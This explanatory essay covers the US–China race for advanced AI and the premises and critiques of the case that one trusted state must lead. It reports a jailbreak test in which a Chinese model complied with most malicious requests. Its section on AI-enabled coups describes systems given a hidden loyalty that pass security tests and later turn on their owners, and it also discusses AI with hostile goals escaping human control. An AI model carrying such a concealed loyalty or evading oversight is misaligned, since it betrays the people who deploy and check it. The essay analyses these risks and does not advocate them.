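# The US–China race for advanced AI and the argument that a single trusted state must lead

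## What the United States and China are competing to build

Most of the companies that build the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models are in the United States and China, and politicians, executives and journalists commonly call the rivalry between the two countries a race. Many American officials, AI companies and analysts argue that the United States, alone or at the head of an alliance of democracies, must reach the most advanced AI before China does. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, a leading American developer, sets out this view in full. Critics answer that racing makes accidents, war and the loss of human control over AI more likely. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "the most advanced AI" can mean a somewhat better chatbot or a machine that can outthink any human, and "race" can mean competition for customers or for global dominance.

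### The technology and its vocabulary

Today's leading models are general-purpose, so one model can write a letter, debug a program and summarise a medical paper. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers make one. They start with a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections vary in strength, and feed it billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections. Their strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Assembling everything needed to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

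*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a frontier model in the summer of 2026. An unchanged model can be at the frontier in June and well behind it a year later, as more capable models are released.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition that requires all or almost all cognitive tasks, and they describe AGI as hypothetical. An employer could, for example, use a single AGI system as an accountant, a programmer or a patent lawyer and get work as good as a competent person's in each job.

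*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over humans in physics, medicine, persuasion and military planning as well.

Since September 2026, the word "superintelligence" has been easy to confuse with the US government's new term for AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order by President Donald Trump that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* says the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. An American official who talks of leading in "Super Intelligence" may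 therefore mean only existing AI, such as the software that drafts letters today.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI, and it comes in degrees. In a modest case, a model writes part of the training code for its successor. In the full case, AI systems design, train and test their successors without any human work, and those successors then do the same, perhaps much faster. Anthropic describes AI as increasingly speeding up the development of new models, which suggests that developers are partway to the full case. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that nobody knows what conditions the full version would require or where it would level off.

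*Compute* is the processing power, chiefly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. One example is Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processor cards in a hall of about 2,000 square metres in Zhengzhou, central China. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times, estimated that the cluster could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's domestic demand for AI output if it were used only to answer users. Training new models requires the same chips, so a country short of compute has to choose between training new models and serving existing ones.

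An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Journalists usually call such models "open-source", although strictly that term also requires the release of training data and code. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove any built-in safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen models are the best-known Chinese example. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

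*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Laboratories everywhere do some of it, but the two countries disagree over its use on a large scale and without permission. Anthropic accuses laboratories in China of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Beijing has rejected such accusations as baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

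### What goes into a frontier model

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, talent, algorithms and money, and the two countries are strong in different ones.

The American side is far ahead in chips. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. Anthropic cites a comparison of company roadmaps in which Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as its American counterpart Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter limits on their chip supply, so its choice of figures deserves some caution, but Wang also sees the gap widening. American export controls, which require licences for selling advanced chips to China, account for part of the gap. The lead also depends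 on firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, which is one reason advocates speak of an alliance and not just of the United States.

China's greatest strength is electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has added about 200 gigawatts and is building no nuclear plants. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe an "electron gap" between the countries. American developers can buy the best chips but struggle to find power for them. Chinese developers have the power but struggle to get the best chips, which is the harder problem for now because more electricity cannot replace the chips needed to train a model.

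The United States has more money behind its AI development than China. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Anthropic puts Beijing's support for Chinese AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is corporate spending in a single year and the second is state money over an unspecified period, but the difference in scale is real. Chinese laboratories also earn much less from customers.

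It is harder to say which country leads in talent. China produces far more of the top researchers, according to an analysis reported by TIME of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Many of them end up working in America, where the pay is better and there is more compute for experiments. America's appeal may be weakening. The share who work in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, and the United States has since introduced a $100,000 fee on visas for foreign talent.

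Algorithms are the methods that turn chips and data into a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning with its V3.2 model, probably with far less compute. Brookings credits much of this to real engineering, such as a technique that lets the model attend to selected parts of a text instead of all of it, but allows that distillation may have helped. Anthropic argues, however, that better algorithms increase what a developer can do with its compute but do not replace it. Laboratories find these algorithms by running experiments on chips, so the side with more chips should also find more algorithms. Both points can be true, since scarcity gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to use less compute, and American engineers can adopt whatever the Chinese publish.

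Neither country is short of data. Anthropic counts plentiful data among China's strengths, and Chinese developers get more by distilling American models.

### The developers and their governments

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Meta, also publicly traded, is a fourth large developer. OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately owned in July 2026, when DW reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

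The leading Chinese developers are mostly private-sector companies too. Alibaba, a listed internet group, makes Qwen. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao. DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are younger firms that were both seeking stock market listings in 2026. MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi also build models, and Huawei supplies chips and its own AI products.

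*Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Brookings, 2026) contrasts private investment in America with state planning in China. This is accurate but incomplete, because Washington also shapes its developers, mainly through persuasion and rules about what they and their suppliers may sell to China. When the White House presented an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

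Beijing exerts more control over AI companies than Washington does. Its "AI Plus" programme steers companies towards using AI in factories, schools and hospitals. Its regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", which Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, interprets as loyalty to the Communist Party's view of history and morality. In 2020, regulators cracked down on the businesses of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. Wang thinks the heads of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can never forget that the state could do the same to them.

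The Chinese state and Chinese laboratories do not always want the same thing. When Washington relaxed its limits on one Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Laboratories that wanted the chip for training then faced restrictions from both governments.

### Four contests under one name

People who talk about the "AI race" may have any of at least four contests in mind.

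The contest to build the best model dominates American discussion. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes the American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence "wins everything". Anthropic also ranks this contest first, but for the more modest reason that better models help a country in all the other contests.

The United States and China are also competing to get AI into more of their own factories, offices and public services. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming for this rather than AGI. China's stated goal, in VandeHei's summary, is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of its economy by 2030, and the United States has no equivalent. China also has more machines to put AI into, having installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A country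 with the second-best model could come out ahead through wider adoption, as Anthropic accepts despite its emphasis on the frontier.

The United States and China also compete for markets abroad, and which country is ahead depends on whether one counts users or revenue. Chinese companies give many of their models away. According to Brookings, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. American companies still collect far more revenue.

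The last is military use. Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces have bought AI systems from commercial developers, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects armies to field a new capability within weeks of a model's arrival, faster than they have usually adopted new technology. That sounds most plausible for cyberattacks, because an attacker would need little beyond the model itself. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help.

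Competition over adoption, sales and military use has no end point. China has set a target for 2030, but its economy will keep changing after that. Market and military leads also erode. Meta's Llama was the standard open model until Qwen overtook it, and Drexel recalls that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point at which one side wins for good.

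Only the contest for the best model could have a permanent winner, and only if the leader's AI at some point improves itself, or increases its owner's power, so fast that nobody can catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition Mateusz quotes is "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination".

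Being richer or better armed than every rival does not meet this bar if the rivals can still refuse to obey. In an online reading group that KatjaGrace hosted on Bostrom's chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant offered the first year of the atomic bomb as a possible example of meeting it, since the United States might have dominated the world if it had been willing to destroy Soviet cities. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the German invasion.

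Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has written of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. Taken literally, they describe a lesser advantage, since a state can be militarily superior to another without being able to dictate to it.

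In late 2026 the United States has the better models. Wang puts its lead at six to nine months. VandeHei puts it at about half a year but warns that there is no rock-solid way to measure it. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. China is adding more electricity, has more robots, and makes the cheap open models that developers around the world download most.

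## The case for one trusted leader, premise by premise

The argument that the United States must keep its lead over China has had much the same shape since 2024. In that year Leopold Aschenbrenner published "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and most later versions follow its steps:

1. Very powerful AI is near, probably a matter of years.
2. Whoever has it first will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage over everyone else.
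3. China is able to build it and will try.
4. An authoritarian lead would be much worse than a democratic one.
5. A binding agreement between the rivals to hold back is unlikely to last.
6. A comfortable lead would give the leader time to make its AI safe.

The conclusion is that the trusted side, either the United States alone or together with other democracies, must lead. Dario Amodei has defended a similar case in several essays, and his company, Anthropic, turned it into policy proposals in its 2028 paper, published in May 2026. They differ from Aschenbrenner on several points, some of them important.

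### How a head start could become dominance

Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and writes instead of "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it might be only one or two years away but could also take considerably longer. His evidence is that models improved steadily over a decade as developers added compute, and that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code. This is good evidence that progress will continue for a while but weaker evidence that it will lead to AI that beats people at nearly everything, and Amodei accepts that the trend may not hold.

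Aschenbrenner starts from the same expectation and considers what the first owner could do. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work day and night, many of them on weapons, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would take over factory work, so the leader could also build huge numbers of drones and missile interceptors. He thinks this would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and interceptors would stop whatever remained. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly enough. He also admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow all this down, which is a large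 concession because the speed of the whole sequence depends on it.

Amodei's argument for a lasting advantage has fewer steps. He argues that the only defence against drones, hacking or propaganda directed by powerful AI is AI of comparable power, so security depends on rivals having roughly equal AI. That equality may not last, because each generation of models helps to build the next and the leader may pull further ahead.

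The premise that China can compete was the least obvious one when Aschenbrenner wrote, since he ranked China's best models with those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected Beijing to mobilise once it understood the stakes, and then to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He argued that China could add electricity faster than America and could already make usable AI chips, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that theft would be easy. He does not claim to know that this will happen. The Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it". He therefore assumes a full Chinese effort for planning purposes, which may be prudent but is not evidence that such an effort exists. By 2026 Anthropic had firmer grounds for saying that China could compete, since Chinese laboratories had built models only months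 behind the American ones.

### Why the leader's form of government would matter

Dictatorships have always depended on people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that AI could remove this limit. Obedient robot police would not mutiny, and software could read everyone's messages and identify the disloyal, so a dictator with these tools might never fall. Aschenbrenner says his worry goes beyond the claim that "our values are better". He does not know what the right values are, so he wants the leading society to be one that can still notice its mistakes and change course.

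There is already evidence of the danger to people inside China. Anthropic points out that Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a large scale in Xinjiang. The danger to other countries is less certain. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, and *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a state can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad.

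Anthropic also complains about Chinese laboratories' safety practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. This difference concerns what developers currently do about misuse by their customers. The same criticism would apply to a careless developer in a democracy, and it has little bearing on what the Chinese state would do with a lead.

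### Why not agree to slow down?

Aschenbrenner finds it "fanciful" that the rivals would agree to build powerful AI slowly because of its dangers. A government alarmed enough to want a safety treaty, he reasons, would also see that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up. Each side would then have a strong reason to carry on in secret and reach superintelligence first, since even a little cheating might give it a decisive advantage. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither could gain much by cheating, because the other would still be able to destroy it.

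Amodei's objection to a treaty is less categorical than Aschenbrenner's. It depends on the evidence, whereas Aschenbrenner's gets stronger as the stakes rise. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk about export controls, Amodei said that one law can bind all the American companies, but no authority stands above the United States and China. He thought treaties might make AI 10 per cent safer and that governments should take that improvement. He also said that a truly convincing demonstration that AI endangered civilisation might change the calculation, and that the first task of people who want a pause should be to produce one.

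Both men reconcile wanting to win with wanting to be careful by arguing that a close race is especially dangerous. Aschenbrenner writes that with a lead of two months, America would have no margin for safety. Fearing China, it would go straight through the "intelligence explosion", a burst of recursive self-improvement, with no time to check whether people could still control the result. With a lead of two years, it could use part of its advantage to make AI safer. For example, it could delay for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its compute to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

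Amodei made almost the same calculation in ChinaTalk, saying that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be in front. He also distinguished between speeding up, which leaves a country less time to be careful, and slowing its rival down, which leaves it more. This is why he emphasizes export controls so strongly, although he warned that the plan "may be futile".

If the American lead in late 2026 is six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates, a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Neither man shows that two years would be enough for the safety work. Aschenbrenner offers that figure as an example of a healthy lead, but doesn't calculate how long the work would take.

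### Which premises the conclusion cannot do without

The argument that one trusted state must lead depends on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false. The first is that a country gains a large advantage by building powerful AI before others do. Otherwise, coming second would matter little. The second is that China is able and willing to compete. If it weren't, America could lead without hurrying. The third is that a democratic lead would be better than an authoritarian one. If both were equally bad, neither country would be the trusted one. The fourth is that no binding agreement could hold. If one could, the best course might be for nobody to race.

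The premise that powerful AI is near matters more to the policy of withholding chips from China than to the principle that America should lead. If powerful AI were thirty years away, America might still want to build it first, but withholding chips would not be enough. Amodei thinks China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. In 2025 he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest. He would refuse to sell China chips even if he expected a longer wait, but the controls can give democracies a decisive head start only if powerful AI arrives before Chinese chipmakers catch up.

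The safety premise matters more the harder AI is to control. Readers who expect control to be easy can drop the premise and still want America to lead, but it is essential for anyone who fears losing control, because without it, racing for the lead also brings that danger closer. The premise also depends on the leader slowing down when necessary, which may be hard for a country that has spent years telling itself it must win.

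All six premises also assume, without stating it, that whoever builds powerful AI will be able to control it. If nobody can, it matters much less who builds it. The first of Amodei's five categories of risk is AI with hostile goals of its own. He thinks this is possible but not inevitable.

### Amodei's position from 2024 to mid-2026

Amodei's first detailed proposal, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), was for a coalition. He called it the "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A group of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips away from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to every country that backed them, until even their worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991",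 a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

The success of a Chinese laboratory led Amodei to restate the case in terms of chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China obtained that many, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become durable. He said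 he wanted to keep China from military dominance while letting it enjoy AI's scientific and medical benefits.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked those most likely to use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. Denying them chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said and done before. That is plainly right about export controls, but the emphasis on abuse by democracies matters to the argument, because someone who ranks his own side as the second-greatest threat cannot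 be satisfied with its victory alone. Amodei therefore wanted to ban democratic governments from using mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own people.

By mid-2026, Amodei was proposing to make the coalition something like a treaty organisation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that its members remain sovereign, share chips freely with one another, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. Any country could join if it renounced AI-powered repression and protected civil liberties at home, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The coalition would continue to deny chips to its adversaries. He also wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable, which might seem to meet the condition he had set in 2025 for an agreement with China,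 but he still saw a threat to public safety and not yet to humanity. The essays on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown so that safety work can keep up, came only in the autumn.

### One state, an alliance or a single project

Advocates do not all want the same leader. Aschenbrenner writes in some places that the United States must win and in others that an alliance of democracies must. The case against authoritarian rule supports leadership by any democracy, or several together, and the reason for choosing America is that it has the best models. Amodei sets a weaker minimum in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is that no authoritarian country should be the first to have AI that builds better AI. A British or Japanese breakthrough would satisfy that.

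*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) also supports the coalition version. It called for a defence and intelligence agenda for the United States and its partners that goes far beyond checking the safety of commercial products. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, two of its four authors, later commented on drafts of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Agreement among such works is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their authors had reached it separately.

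Events in June 2026 showed a practical difference between leadership by an alliance and leadership by a single state. On 12 June Washington issued an export-control order, and Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Late that month the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI components and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that they were helping to protect the American supply chain while Washington restricted their access to the best models. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again.

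The word "alliance" covers different arrangements. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the phrase "enduring global alliance" (quoted in MeriTalk) and proposed exporting American chips, models and standards to every country willing to join it. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) disputes that this amounts to partnership. The difference matters for trust because allies who share in decisions can restrain the leader, while allies who only buy its products have little say in how it uses its power.

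A third possibility is a single company or project under state direction. Aschenbrenner wants the government to "lock down" the laboratories against spies and says the laboratories have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence services. His next chapter, "The Project", discusses a state-run project. A single project might be easier to guard, and it would not have to race a domestic competitor. It would also put more power in fewer hands, which is much of the reason to fear an authoritarian lead. Amodei prefers several companies under a common legal framework, and he worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI entirely "to either governments or companies". The six premises don't show that one project would be better than several.

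### First, ahead or alone

A country can be first to build powerful AI, even if only by a week. It can stay ahead for years. Or it can have a monopoly, so that no rival has such AI at all. Aschenbrenner's hopes for a military advantage and for safety depend on a long lead, while Amodei's 2025 essay describes an at least temporary monopoly for America and its allies.

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that the United States should build a clear lead over China in AI. In the paper's good scenario, Washington closes the loopholes through which Chinese laboratories obtain American chips and curbs their distillation of American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is widening, so China cannot match that year's advances until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies and customers, who strengthen it further. In the bad scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open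 or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts AI faster than its rivals, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres supply cheap models to a growing part of the world.

This bad scenario looks more like 2026 than like a Chinese victory. In the announcement accompanying the paper, Anthropic warns that China might overtake America, but in the scenario America still has slightly better models. Anthropic fears that the lead will be too small to be useful. It expects that in a close race, companies will release models without prudent safety measures and governments will put off regulation. It also thinks safety talks with China will go best when America is well ahead. The two scenarios illustrate this view but cannot test it, because Anthropic chose both the policies and their results. It did not include a scenario in which tighter controls fail or two evenly matched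 countries reach an agreement.

Anthropic's doubts about the word "race" are also in tension with its urgency. It writes that it may be possible to "lock in" a lead and that the chance to do so will not necessarily last long. Its reason is that an advantage in chips compounds through better algorithms. This is a milder form of the claim that the first to arrive gains a lasting advantage. Without it, America could make up later for an opportunity missed in 2026 in a contest with no finish line, and the two-year deadline would be hard to justify.

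Even a short head start in AI can help. Because an American company built Claude Mythos Preview first, the developers of Firefox could use it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But this doesn't establish the bolder claim that a year's lead would decide a war, much less that America could keep such models from China indefinitely.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would not prevent repression inside China, since the police could use models that were a year or two old. Amodei accepts that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and he fears that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic spheres. Democracies could prevent these outcomes only by keeping powerful AI from such governments altogether, or by persuading or forcing them to change how they rule. Either would be far harder than staying ahead, and evidence that America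 has better models or more chips does not show that democracies could do it.

### Companies that profit from the argument

Anthropic would gain from much of what it recommends. Limits on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. The Decoder reported that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues more broadly that Washington's stance of promoting AI at home and holding back China paralleled the AI industry's lobbying.

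Companies can profit from saying things that are true, so a commercial interest in the argument does not settle whether it is sound. Companies' interests also differ. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that export controls will send Chinese customers to Huawei, a position that suits Nvidia as well as the controls suit Anthropic. Amodei has also asked for rules that would bind his own company, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Those rules might still favour a large company that can afford to comply, so his support for them does not prove that he is disinterested.

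Outsiders can judge for themselves whether a two-year lead would leave more time for safety work than a two-month lead, regardless of who makes the argument. Anthropic's reports of Chinese distillation need more caution, because the company has a stake in how serious the problem looks and holds the account records needed to check the reports.

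## Whether any one state can be trusted with the lead

The claim that an authoritarian lead would be much worse than a democratic one requires only that the United States be a safer owner of very powerful AI than China. This is easier to defend than the claim that the United States can be trusted with such a lead, and the two are easily confused. A country could be much safer than its rival and still be dangerous if it were able to overpower everyone else.

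### Why an authoritarian lead might be worse

The case starts with what the Chinese state already does, including its surveillance in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that it recently put a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from that region, in concentration camps. Beijing has described the camps as vocational training centres. He adds that the state crushed a free Hong Kong, censors text messages and recruits citizens to report on their neighbours. When a Chinese citizen attends a protest abroad, the police may call in their family at home. Amodei says Beijing also exports surveillance technology to other autocracies.

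Most of this still takes many people. Amodei describes four tools that could replace them. Powerful AI might break into almost any computer and identify even people who disagree with the government but have never said so. Personal AI agents that people had used for years could gradually change what those people believe. Armed drones could follow every citizen. The fourth, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, is strategic advice on how to use the other three.

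Some people fear that an autocrat with obedient AI systems might never lose power. A bad democratic government, by contrast, can lose an election, and the next one can undo much of what it did. This ability to correct mistakes is the best argument for preferring that a democracy lead, because it holds even if democracies are neither wise nor kind.

China's repression at home is a weaker argument for an American lead, though, since China could still use AI to police its own people if it came second. Who should lead depends on how China would treat other countries, and there is less evidence about that. Aschenbrenner cites Beijing's threats against Taiwan and its wish for a China-centred world order. These are good reasons to worry, but they fall well short of showing that China would try to rule the world if it could.

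### What "trusted" would have to mean

A state's leaders change, so their character is a weak basis for trusting it. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, cites Polybius, a Greek scholar of the second century BC. He thought the Roman republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could check one another, and not simply because Romans were virtuous. On this view, a trusted state is one whose rulers would harm their own interests by abusing their power, whatever their character.

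There are some fairly concrete tests of whether a state can be trusted with powerful AI. Can a court order the government to switch a system off, and will the government obey? Can voters remove the people who control it, and can journalists find out what it is doing? Can the legislature forbid the executive to use it in certain ways? Will the state let other countries run their own affairs even when it could coerce them? The last test is the hardest for any democracy to pass, because its courts and elections exist mainly to protect its own citizens.

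President Trump seems to have a different idea of trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a September 2026 *New York Times* headline reporting his view that reining in AI takes only a smart president. Polybius would have objected that the next president may not be as capable.

Whether a state can be trusted also depends on who is doing the trusting. An American can vote against the US government or sue it. A Dutch minister can do neither, but has some bargaining power because the world's best chips depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A farmer in Sichuan has no say in what Washington does, and little more in what Beijing does. "Trusted" may therefore be a fair description of the United States for the American but a poor one for the farmer.

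### Power over a rival is also power at home

Some critics accept most of the case for racing but argue that racing would defeat its own purpose. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also agree that an American-dominated world would be better than a Chinese or Russian one, provided America stays a liberal democracy. But some company, project leader or part of the national security establishment would have to run the system. If the system could defeat the Chinese armed forces, the few people in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. A coup would be much more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on those few people's goodwill and competence.

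Katzke and Futerman draw on an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about superintelligence and republican constitutions. Republics have a long record of keeping despotic power within bounds, but superintelligence might be so powerful that no limits on it would be credible. A race meant to save democracy would then end it, and the best a country could hope for would be "enlightened despotism", meaning good rule by someone nobody can remove.

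*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 study by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group might seize power even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning until nobody could stop them. Only the first requires control of the state. Tom Davidson, who worked on the study, also warns in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that democratic institutions may struggle to keep up with innovation at machine speed.

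People who build AI have worried about this for years. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites a 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, said they feared that Elon Musk could become a dictator "if he chose to" by controlling the company that controlled AGI. Amodei compares the danger to the East India Company, a trading firm that took on many state powers.

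Advocates of an American lead can answer that a democracy can bind itself in advance. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes specific laws to apply this rule. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps through an "off switch" controlled by judges or a legal review panel. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, even for policing. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. These proposals are sensible and would deal with several of the dangers above. But they are still only proposals, and Amodei himself complains that legislation moves far more slowly than AI.

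The seriousness of the domestic danger depends on the size of the lead. If American models are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a president probably can't use them to defeat China's army or America's own. But a lead that small also doesn't bring the dominance that made the race seem urgent. The larger the advantage over China that advocates promise, the more they have to explain about who would control it at home. A government might also become dangerous to its own citizens long before it could dominate China, because watching and intimidating unarmed people is much easier than disarming a nuclear power.

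The US can be far ahead of China in AI without concentrating that power in one person's hands if courts, legislators, opposition parties and rival companies all have access to models about as good as the president's. *AI-enabled coups* similarly recommends that several bodies share access to the best systems and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. However, a race creates pressure against sharing access this widely.

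### The pull towards secrecy

A country racing to build advanced AI will want fewer people to know how it works, because it fears theft, and fewer people able to block its decisions, because it is in a hurry. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence built in a race would come from an unaccountable process, because its builders would have to work fast, in secret and without public input. They think a safe system would need to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier would. They also think that deciding which principles it should put above its operators' instructions takes political debate as well as engineering, but a secret project leaves little time or room for that debate.

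*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that America can beat China at building the best models but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian system loses nothing at home by concentrating power. A democracy that centralises its AI to win therefore competes on its rival's terms and gives up its own advantage, which is that many independent groups can try different things.

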